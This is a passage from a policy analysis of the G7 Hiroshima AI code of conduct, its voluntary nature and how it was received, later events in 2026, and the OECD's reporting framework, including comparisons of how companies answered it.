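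The G7 did not qualify the phrase "facilitate terrorism". Read literally, the phrase would put a company in breach if a terrorist used its model to translate a leaflet. The G7 can hardly have intended that, so developers have to judge for themselves what the phrase covers, and the G7 did not name anyone to review their decisions.

### Catastrophic risk or an unranked list

Journalists emphasized very different risks when they reported on the code. Information Age put self-replication in its headline. Kyodo, whose report appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2023), described the new texts as an effort to address "privacy concerns and the risk of misuse". Both descriptions are accurate because the code lists a wide range of risks.

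The code is arguably an early official recognition of catastrophic risk, and the G7 reached it quickly for a group that works by consensus. In May, the leaders' list of topics did not include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by AI or self-replication. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported testing for these dangerous capabilities, but only seven American companies had promised to do it. By the end of October, seven governments and the EU wanted every developer of the most advanced systems to do the same.

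The code does not rank its seven risks, which include nuclear weapons and breaches of data protection law. It says developers should act in a way that is "commensurate to the risks", but gives them no way to compare those risks. A company with 100 days for testing could use 95 on bias and five on biological weapons, and defend this as "appropriate". The only hint of a priority is a sentence about reducing the seven risks, "in particular systemic risks", another term that the code does not define.

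A fixed ranking of risks would also have had problems, because the most serious risks vary by system. An image generator is much more useful to a forger than to a bomb maker, so its developer should probably worry about disinformation first. The G7 could have had each developer rank the risks of its own system and publish the reasons.

On balance, the code is more a broad list of risks than a warning about catastrophe. The G7 recognized several capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, but did not single out catastrophic risks for stricter measures. In their 30 October statement, the G7 leaders referred only to "risks" and named none of the seven in the code, though the same governments used the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

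### Loss of control in the texts of 2026

Three years later, a G7 text did mention loss of control. France, which held the presidency in 2026, hosted an online meeting of digital ministers on 20 October and issued a chair's statement on "frontier" models, a common term for the most capable ones. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation. France put cybersecurity problems in one group of risks, along with unintended behaviour that could lead to loss-of-control scenarios. The other group was misuse by malicious actors, either for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

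This account of the risks is much shorter than the code's and concentrates on severe harm. Bias, disinformation, privacy and the chain reaction do not appear in either group. Nuclear risks are missing too, which leaves the three kinds of weapon on the White House list of 2023. The narrower focus is partly due to the agenda, since the session was about AI security and the ministers discussed the protection of young people separately. The omission of bias therefore does not show that the G7 had lost interest in it.

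A chair's statement also carries less weight than a declaration adopted by all members. According to 春夏冬, the ministers "discussed" measures that developers could take at every stage, including before and during release, which is close to what action 1 already covered. The ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work, including when a serious, fast-moving development involving frontier models affects several fields. The G7's existing channels are split between digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. A group connecting them would be useful in the kind of cascade that the chain-reaction item describes, but members have not decided to create one.

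On 9 November 2026, less than three weeks after the ministers' meeting, governments, companies and civil society groups signed a declaration in Paris, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and named the Hiroshima process among the earlier efforts that had contributed to this work. They wanted the framework to focus on dangerous misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended. The declaration therefore names loss of control explicitly, whereas the code at most implies it by mentioning self-replication.

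The signatories also went further than the code on what should happen after an evaluation. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardized format, so that people can compare them. They committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under the authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation, whereas developers largely choose their own standards under the code.

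The official copies of the declaration differ on verification. The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as the areas that urgently need results. Canada's copy lists only the first three. It matters which wording the signatories approved, because verification would mean that somebody checks what developers report.

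Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Google and Meta were not on the list that Canada published that day. Of the six governments listed, only Canada and France belong to the G7; the others were Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration remains open to new signatories, but without the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and the EU, it cannot substitute for a revised G7 code.

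## Why the G7 chose voluntary commitments

The G7 describes the code as "voluntary guidance" in its first sentence. The G7 chose this form because it cannot make law, its members disagreed about how to regulate AI, and several governments wanted developers to act before new laws could take effect.

### The G7 cannot legislate

A G7 text becomes law only if a national legislature or the EU enacts it. In October 2023 the leaders had no way to require anything of OpenAI or Google, so in the code they "call on" organizations to follow the actions it lists.

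Although the code itself is not law, the G7 leaders could have promised to legislate at home. In 2021 the G7's finance ministers backed a minimum tax of at least 15% on large multinational companies, and the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada later passed laws to apply one. A similar promise on AI might have covered testing before release. Instead, the G7 left its members free to take "their own unique approaches" to the code's actions, which could include not legislating.

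### Members disagreed about regulation

In 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, a detailed statute, while Japan and the United States had taken a more hands-off approach to boost economic growth (Foo, 2023). A binding common text would have required the EU to loosen the Act or the others to adopt something closer to it.

A voluntary code did not require any government to change its position. The European Commission could present the code as an addition to binding rules. The White House could treat the code as an international version of the commitments it had already obtained from American companies, and Japan could keep relying on guidelines.

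This disagreement probably mattered more than the G7's lack of legal power. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, can draft binding treaties, and all the G7 members took part in its work on an AI convention, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa note. These governments did not agree on uniform duties for developers there either. The convention, adopted in May 2024, lets each state either apply its principles to private companies or address the risks from companies by other means.

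### Governments wanted something at once

The clearest evidence of urgency is in the code's preamble. The G7 wanted organizations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It therefore expected further measures, though "governance" approaches need not be laws.

Officials had argued since May that a voluntary code was needed until regulation caught up. Margrethe Vestager presented the transatlantic code as a stopgap and called the AI Act's expected start date "obviously way too late" (Blenkinsop, 2023, *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*). The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said there was "almost always a gap" between the arrival of a technology and governments working out how to regulate it. In October Věra Jourová, another Commission vice-president, told the Kyoto forum that a code would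 be a bridge until regulation was in place, Foo reported.

The G7 also had a geopolitical motive. The Star reported that Western powers feared China could set global standards unless they acted together. Vestager wanted citizens to see "that democracies can deliver".

A voluntary code is quicker to adopt than a new statute, but enforcing existing law can be quicker still, as Italy's order against ChatGPT had shown. Governments could have asked their regulators to coordinate their use of existing powers, although those powers did not cover every risk the code addressed.

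### The case for a voluntary code

The G7 finished its code a little over five months after the Hiroshima summit. The EU needed more than three years to turn the Commission's 2021 proposal into law, and the law's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, 21 months after the code came out. The G7 was faster partly because it borrowed American wording and postponed some of the work by leaving difficult terms undefined.

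A voluntary code is also easier to revise. If the members agreed that developers should test for loss of control, they could add that to the code without a vote in any parliament. But revisions still require agreement, and the members had published none by May 2026, although the technology had changed a great deal since 2023.

The argument based on common ground has held up better. Most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that compatible rules would spare these companies duplicate costs. Companies would get the full saving only if regulators accepted each other's assessments, which no member had promised to do.

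A code can also affect companies without any new legislation. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe several ways in which this can happen:

- Companies may adopt it as part of good corporate governance, or to prepare for rules they expect later.
- Customers may write it into contracts. A hospital could require its supplier to follow the code, and then sue for breach of contract if the supplier did not.
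- Courts may consider it in liability cases. If a model helped cause an accident, a judge might ask whether the developer had done the testing that the G7 recommended.

Supporters also expected the code to become a base for later law, since legislators could reuse wording that governments had already accepted.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a voluntary code is that a company can ignore it without paying a fine or losing access to any market. But a public promise to follow the code can have legal consequences. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that falsely claimed to follow the code would risk enforcement. That risk also gives a careless developer a reason not to make the promise, so the companies most likely to make it are those that already do much of what the code requires.

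Critics can also object that nobody verifies what companies do. The G7 partly conceded this in the code by promising to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms". That promise led to the OECD's questionnaire, in which companies describe their own conduct. The questionnaire is better than nothing, but companies' answers are weak evidence if nobody checks them.

Voluntary rules can include much stronger checks. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering are not legally binding. Experts from other countries assess how well each country applies them, and the task force publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks more wary of doing business there. The G7 could have asked for independent assessors without making the code law. Vestager had mentioned external audits as a possible part of the transatlantic code, according to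 Blenkinsop, but the G7 removed the word "audits" from its principles before publishing them.

The code's vague terms are another weakness. Looser wording made agreement possible and let organizations of very different sizes use the same text, but this defence has become weaker as technical standards have appeared and the G7 has not changed the wording.

Another complaint is that companies helped to write their own duties. Much of the code comes from commitments that the White House had agreed with American developers. Governments can reply that developers know what is technically possible, and that the G7 added three subjects beyond those commitments. However, on two of the three, technical standards and training data, the code uses its weakest wording, encouraging companies to act rather than saying that they should.

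On balance, the G7 had strong reasons to choose a voluntary code in 2023, because the alternative was probably no common text at all. It had much weaker reasons to leave the code without independent checks, because those would not have required legislation.

### How companies and civil society received it

Companies that commented on the code were favourable. Inflection AI, one of the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, published *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* and listed all eleven actions under the words "we support them all". It also gave a business reason, saying it valued the code for extending those commitments to other countries and "harmonizing standards".

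Inflection wrote that the code "requires" companies to publish policies on AI governance, although the code is voluntary. Inflection also reproduced only the headings of the code's actions, so a reader could learn that the company supported "robust security controls" but not whether it had a program for detecting dishonest employees. The following month, Anthropic said more cautiously that the code would "inform" its practices, but it gave no more detail.

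Support of this kind required little of companies. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) describes the code as the first concrete guidance for AI companies across the G7, but notes that governments were still trying to persuade companies to commit and had released no list of signatories.

Some press coverage made the code sound firmer than it was. VentureBeat reported that the G7 would introduce monitoring tools "to hold organizations accountable". In the code, the tools are meant to "help organizations stay accountable", which suggests assistance rather than enforcement.

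Civil society's response to the code is harder to trace, partly because the British AI Safety Summit at Bletchley opened two days after the G7 published it and drew much of the attention. On the day of publication, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, criticized the summit in an open letter for marginalizing the communities and workers most affected by AI. Their criticism of the summit also partly applied to the G7's consultation, given the list of speakers at Kyoto.

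### Comparing the code with members' policies

Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared each of the eleven actions with one main document from each G7 jurisdiction and found them highly compatible. The table summarizes their comparison, with France, Germany and Italy again grouped under the EU.

| Jurisdiction | Document compared with the code | Binding? | Actions with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Voluntary code on advanced generative AI (September 2023) | No | 8 (research), 9 (global challenges) |
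| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Yes | None |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (April 2024) | No | None |
| United Kingdom | *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (October 2023) | No | 9 (global challenges) |
| United States | White House voluntary commitments (July 2023) | No | 11 (data and copyright) |

The overlap is real but less significant than it looks. Four of the five documents are voluntary, so the comparison mostly shows that governments were recommending similar things. The code drew on the American commitments, and Japan's guidelines incorporate the Hiroshima principles directly, so close matches in those two rows are unsurprising. The British document also uses a phrase from the G7's draft principles, "data input controls and audits", in a heading.

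Rules on the same subject can also differ in how demanding they are. For action 4, Habuka and Socol de la Osa match the code's request to "work towards" reporting incidents with articles of the AI Act that require companies to report serious ones. A company could satisfy the code by occasionally sharing information in an industry forum and still break European law.

### Proposals for a stronger code

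Habuka and Socol de la Osa accept that the code has no guarantee of compliance, but they want to improve it rather than replace it. Besides a shared vocabulary and a standard format for transparency reports, they propose:

- a framework for sorting systems by potential harm, perhaps borrowing from the AI Act's categories;
- a common format for reporting incidents;
- certification and registration of high-risk advanced systems, followed by repeated audits;
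- ways for people to obtain explanations and remedies when AI harms them;
- special rules for governments' own use of AI, with a legal basis, oversight and redress;
- a wider scope that covers companies and people who deploy or use advanced AI.

Much of the detail would come from existing material, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the US AI Risk Management Framework. This is sensible because the G7 has no permanent staff to write technical rules and companies already use these documents.

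Some of the proposals would be much harder to adopt than others. Officials could agree on an incident form in a few meetings. Certification would need an organization to issue certificates and a way to withdraw them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that members discuss making compensation easier to obtain by shifting the burden of proof, so that a developer might have to show that its system did not cause an injury. A voluntary code cannot shift that burden, because courts apply national law.

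Adding risk categories to the code would also reopen the dispute that led the G7 to make it voluntary. Members that had resisted European-style regulation would have little reason to accept its risk categories there.

### Did the code lead to law?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought the code could enter national policy in each jurisdiction. Governments could refer to it by name, copy its content or use it to coordinate their own rules. Their survey ended in 2024, and later events partly test the claim that a voluntary code is a step towards law.

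The EU offers the best evidence that the G7's voluntary commitments influenced binding law. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes the Hiroshima list of risks in a recital, though a recital creates no duty of its own. The Act also provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models, and those preparing them must take account of international approaches. The G7 influenced how the EU described some risks, but it did not cause the EU to legislate, since the Commission had proposed the Act two years before the Hiroshima summit.

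Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out ways to meet these requirements. It covers many of the same topics as the Hiroshima code, but it details duties that are law under the Act.

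Companies may decline to sign the EU code, as Meta did, but they still have to obey the Act, and the Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026. This answers the objection about penalties while keeping the code voluntary, since signing is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that declines the Hiroshima code has no similar obligation to show compliance.

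Japan's 2024 business guidelines draw on the Hiroshima texts more directly than any other national document in the comparison, but the guidelines are voluntary too. In February 2024 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law for advanced foundation models. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, it would have required developers to follow seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of a model's specifications.

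The AI law that Japan passed in May 2025 is much lighter. It promotes research and use and allows the government to investigate problems and give advice, but developers who ignore that advice face no fines. The law also requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, and the Hiroshima texts are an obvious candidate for those norms. Japan sponsored the code but did not use the law to make the code's actions legally binding.

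President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the code both drew on the White House commitments, so their resemblance does not show that one came from the other. The order went further by requiring developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress because the order rested on presidential authority. Shortly before the 2026 G7 summit, Trump signed his own order outlining a framework for overseeing advanced AI, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

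California has come closer to making the code's subjects law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Violations, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The G7 had asked for similar policies and reports, but without deadlines or penalties.

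California's Act closely resembles the Hiroshima code, but the state had a more direct source. The legislature cited a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, and by 2025 several large developers were already publishing safety frameworks. The Act is better evidence that voluntary practices can become law than that the Hiroshima code itself became law.

The Council of Europe's convention is an even weaker example. Negotiations began before the Hiroshima process, and the treaty's obligations fall on states. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that the convention includes remedies for people whose rights are violated, which they want the G7 to add to its code. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it, but it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it.

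The other routes were less productive. Canada's AI bill, which Habuka and Socol de la Osa considered a clear opportunity to include the code's principles, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The temporary guidance that was supposed to precede the law remained in place.

These cases support only a modest version of the bridge argument. The code gave governments some shared wording and gave developers something to follow while the EU finished its law. There is little sign that it led any government without a firm plan for legislation to develop one.

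### The Evian summit of June 2026

By June 2026 the debate had moved from what developers should do to who should have access to their models. On 12 June, three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, ABC News reported. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

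The US order showed how quickly a government can act when it already has binding powers. It also showed other G7 members that such an order could cut them off from American technology without their consent. A common code for developers, voluntary or binding, would not have protected them unless it also restricted governments.

On 17 June the leaders held a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set shared rules for AI. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei wanted coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a common framework for controlling access to the most powerful models. He also raised the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

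OpenAI's Sam Altman instead favoured a permanent international body that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. The Hiroshima code lacks something like this. If such a body could examine models itself, governments would no longer have to rely on developers' descriptions of their own tests.

Carney was open to American leadership, but the lunch produced no agreement. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) also reported that no binding commitments emerged. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

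The executives had reasons to want common rules. On the eve of the lunch, Kirton (2026) argued in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that large technology firms did not want to meet eight sets of national requirements, and that neither they nor the US government wanted 50 more from American states. Common rules, whether strict or lenient, could reduce the cost of meeting differing requirements. The old objection to companies shaping their own duties therefore also applies to the coalition, particularly if its members negotiate in private.

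Governments outside the United States also worried about depending on American technology. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) interpreted the invitation of AI companies from every G7 country as a sign that members wanted to reduce this dependence. A US-led coalition might give them better access to leading models but make the dependence harder to escape. It would also exclude China, whose foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the same day for an AI cooperation organization open to all countries.

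The leaders' written commitments were more limited than the executives' proposals. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, and told a cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate". The statement does not mention the Hiroshima code, but this is weak evidence that leaders had abandoned it, because the statement was about economic growth and was one of nine joint statements from the summit (Euronews, 2026). The G7's digital ministers had welcomed the revised Hiroshima reporting framework under the same French presidency, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

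## Who reports under the code, and what the reports show

The G7 promised to monitor the code, and the main result is an OECD questionnaire that opened 15 months after the code came out. The OECD publishes companies' answers without checking them. By 19 November 2026 it had published 60 reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had each reported twice, while Meta and xAI had never reported.

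### From the pilot to the first questionnaire

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organizations applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from G7 members and outside experts, and tested it from 9 July to 6 September. Twenty organizations from ten countries took part, according to the Italian presidency's summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit other companies' AI. Half of the countries were outside the G7, and none of the organizations came from France or Italy.

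In the OECD's *Pilot phase*, each part of the form opened with the text of an action from the code, followed by questions about it. Under action 1, for example, participants had to explain how they identified the seven risks in the code, including nuclear weapons and events that set off chain reactions. The OECD also asked how long the answers took to write and whether the questions were clear.

The final version, the Reporting Framework, opened on 7 February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. The OECD had regrouped the questions by theme, which reduced repetition.

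| Section | Questions | Example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organization classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Whether it has a program to detect insider threats |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it gives information about the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether and how it trains staff in its risk policies |
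| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Whether it uses watermarks or labels |
| Research and investment | 4 | What it does to reduce social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Which projects support the UN's development goals |

This reorganization left out the seven risks. The 2025 questionnaire does not mention weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or self-replication, so a developer could answer all 39 questions without saying whether it had tested for any of them. But the OECD went further than the code on training data by asking companies directly about their sources.

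Nearly all the questions are open-ended, and only one is yes-or-no. Some have several parts. One, for example, covers the measures a company uses to evaluate risk, who can report problems to it, and whether it rewards people who do. A company could answer the first part at length and leave out the others.

### What the OECD checks

According to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify that an organization comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They may ask for supporting information, which they will not publish, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The organization attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge.

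To report, organizations must be based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another country that has endorsed the OECD's AI principles, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. China meets none of these conditions, so developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot report from there.

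An organization that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire can be listed under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. This gave companies a way to sign up by name, which they lacked in 2023. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, but a customer who sees the brand in a sales brochure may not know that.

The FAQ also lists grounds for delisting an organization, including failing to report for more than a year, giving inaccurate information, and acting inconsistently with its report. The last two give companies some reason to answer accurately, since one that claims to have an insider threat program could lose its listing if it has none. However, the OECD's staff do not look for such problems, so it would probably have to hear about them from a journalist, a former employee or a competitor.

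### The first round of reports

Thirteen companies had promised to take part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the 19 organizations that reported in April 2025, which include all of the thirteen except Amazon. Amazon's report appeared on 31 October.

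Five other organizations reported between May and December: TELUS Digital, Milestone, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys. The OECD's public list therefore contains 25 reports from the first round. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States, and two each from Canada and Germany. Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea each had one. Three G7 countries had none: France, Italy and the United Kingdom.

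Many of these organizations, such as Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, do not build anything close to the most advanced AI. Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports and counted three organizations with fewer than ten employees. The code addresses developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the OECD accepts reports on any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. By that definition, a spam filter could qualify. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many developers of the most advanced AI are following the code.

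The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first round, describes companies' various reasons for reporting. Some treated their report as a diplomatic signal that they accepted international norms, while others were preparing for regulation or wanted to reassure clients. A company could pursue any of these aims without revealing anything unflattering.

### The OECD's analysis

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a working paper that analyses the first 20 reports by theme and describes common practices. The OECD called the results "preliminary insights", which is appropriate because the reports came from a small group of volunteers describing themselves.

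The OECD found that organizations evaluated risk by combining numerical measures with expert judgment. Many used red-teaming, and some used AI tools to help test their systems. Developers of highly capable models also went beyond the code by setting capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

Large technology firms paid more attention to risks to society and had more advanced evaluation methods, while smaller organizations tended to focus on particular applications. This difference is partly reasonable. A firm that adapts someone else's model to answer customers' questions has little reason to test it for biological weapons risks, though it does need to know whether the model's developer did.

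Organizations were weaker on provenance, the subject of action 7. Most told users that they were dealing with AI, through either their policies or their product design. But adoption of watermarks, cryptographic signatures and other technical tools was limited, and mainly larger firms were trying them out. These findings are less favourable than those of Wang and colleagues on American developers, partly because the OECD's sample also included telecommunications companies and consultancies.

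The firms also differed in whom they informed. Companies that sell to the public published documents describing their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. A bank may therefore know much more than its customers about the system it has bought. Organizations often worked with universities and governments, but less often with civil society groups.

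The OECD's summary mostly uses words such as "many" and "most" instead of numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether "many" means eight organizations or 18. The analysis also relies on what the companies wrote, so it is better evidence of what they were willing to claim in public than of what they did.

The clearest sign that reporting changed anything is that several participants told the OECD it had clarified who was responsible for what inside their companies and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. This is believable because a company has to consult its security team before it can answer a question about insider threats. These changes would benefit the company even if nobody outside it read the report.

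Twenty reports cannot support the OECD's claim that transparency is "becoming a norm, not an exception". The analysis covered only organizations that chose to report, and these were likely to be more open than those that did not.

### Why the reports are hard to compare

The OECD launched the framework partly to make companies' practices comparable, but it set no page limit or format. The first 24 reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Microsoft's had 60 pages, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28, Amazon's 23, Fayston Preparatory School's 14 and Anthropic's ten, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

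The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A reader comparing two companies' testing might therefore find that one describes tests of a single model and the other its general policy. Eight organizations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which put AI systems into use. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents.

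Bogen and colleagues argue that this flexibility allowed very different organizations to take part, and they see value in a process that both governments and companies accept. But they found uncertainty about whom the reports were for. An engineer at a rival firm would want technical detail, while a hospital choosing a supplier might need a clear statement of what the system cannot do. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD make the purpose clearer, raise awareness of the framework and strengthen verification. They read the reports, interviewed people involved and received 110 survey responses, with researchers the largest group.

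Ranking the reports is an obvious way to make them more useful, but participants strongly opposed it. They told the OECD that rankings could penalize honesty and discourage companies from reporting. Their concern has some merit, because a company that admitted it had no insider threat program would lose points to one that wrote vaguely about its "security culture". But readers already compare companies informally, so a frank report can look worse than a vague one even without rankings. A ranking that gave no credit for vague answers would remove most of the advantage that vague reports have now.

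### Two answers to one question

The reports by OpenAI and Anthropic appeared nine minutes apart on the evening of 15 April 2025. The framework's first question is how an organization defines or classifies risks, including "unreasonable" ones. This question is especially important because the code doesn't define "unreasonable".

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. Under the framework, OpenAI rates how capable a model is in several dangerous areas. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can release it, and one rated "Critical" needs safeguards before OpenAI can even continue developing it.

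OpenAI also classifies risks more generally as acceptable, needing mitigation or unacceptable. It considers how likely a risk is and how much it could affect users, the public and OpenAI itself. The concerns it lists include help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, along with bias, privacy and inadequate human oversight.

In this answer, OpenAI describes two thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what is supposed to happen at each. It does not explain where the thresholds lie, which models had reached them or how it decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An outsider would need the Preparedness Framework and the test results for a particular model to judge whether OpenAI had followed its own rule.

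Anthropic's answer, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is a single sentence referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. The company answered most of the questionnaire this way. In the sections on risk and security, it referred readers to other Anthropic pages in 15 of its 16 answers. The remaining answer was "yes", to the question about using incident reports to help identify risks, and OpenAI gave the same answer to that question.

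A reader who follows every reference in Anthropic's report can learn a good deal. On reporting problems, for example, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a disclosure policy with a reporting form, bug bounties run through the company HackerOne and an email address for safety issues. But Anthropic can rewrite the pages it refers to at any time, so the report on the OECD's website does not preserve what the company was claiming in April 2025. Readers therefore can't use it to see what has changed from one year to the next, which is one of the main uses of an annual report.

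The length of a company's OECD report is also a poor measure of how open the company is. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and to serve as a public summary under the EU's code of practice. For developers this large, the voluntary report is mainly a guide to documents they publish elsewhere, increasingly because the law requires them. It may be more valuable for companies such as KDDI or TELUS, which are less likely to publish long technical reports on AI safety.

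### Version 2.0

G7 ministers asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the published reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) says the new version was meant to be simpler, particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

Organizations now begin by stating whether they are model developers, which train the underlying models; application developers, which build products on them; or deployers. Each question comes with a recommendation about who should answer it. A hospital, which got little help from the G7's 2023 principles for all AI actors, can now identify itself as a deployer and focus on the questions recommended for deployers.

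The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces many of the open questions with lists of options. An organization can tick "internal red teaming", "independent third-party red teaming" or both, and then say whether a government AI safety institute took part. Readers can now count how many organizations claim to use a given practice, which was difficult when the answers were free text. But the hypothetical companies described earlier, Alder and Birch, could tick the same boxes, because Alder's three outside groups and Birch's three-day consultant would both count as independent third-party testing.

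The new questions on severe risk are much better. Organizations can indicate whether they have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or advanced autonomy. In a required follow-up question, the OECD asks how they decide when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", a term the G7 code does not define. Organizations without formal thresholds can describe their decision-making instead.

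Other questions also cover gaps in the code:

- **Release decisions.** The organization should explain who can approve a release and what evidence that person needs.
- **Outside testers.** It can indicate whether its program for reporting flaws includes legal protection for people who find them.
- **AI agents.** It can describe how it handles systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and the risks that arise when several such systems interact.

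The questions on copyright are less convincing. Some of the options are real safeguards, such as respecting a website's request not to use its content for training. But an organization can also tick a box saying that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of data, or that it prepares data through a "transformative" process. These phrases come from the legal argument that training on copyrighted work is permitted. Ticking either box gives the company's legal position without disclosing whether it used a particular author's books.

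### Who reported in 2026

The OECD published 31 reports under the new version on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. Sixteen of the 31 organizations had also reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The other 15 were new, and nine were French. France had no reports in the first round, so hosting the launch during its presidency probably helped. Japan had seven reports on 2 October, the same number as in April 2025, as 春夏冬 noted. Britain and Italy still had none.

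The four organizations that reported in November were By My Side Labs, SUHUL, Cognisant and Odysai. None of them is a leading developer.

| Developer | First round | Pledged in May 2026 | Second round, to 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Yes | Reported |
| Google | April 2025 | Yes | Reported |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | Yes | Reported |
| Anthropic | April 2025 | No | Reported |
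| Amazon | October 2025 | Yes | No report |
| Cohere | No report | Yes | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Yes | No report |
| Meta | No report | No | No report |
| xAI | No report | No | No report |
| Chinese developers | Not eligible | No | Not eligible |

Meta, Mistral AI and several Chinese companies, none of which has submitted a report, are among the developers best known for publishing model weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor every use of the model or withdraw it, so outsiders have more reason to want a description of the tests it ran before release.

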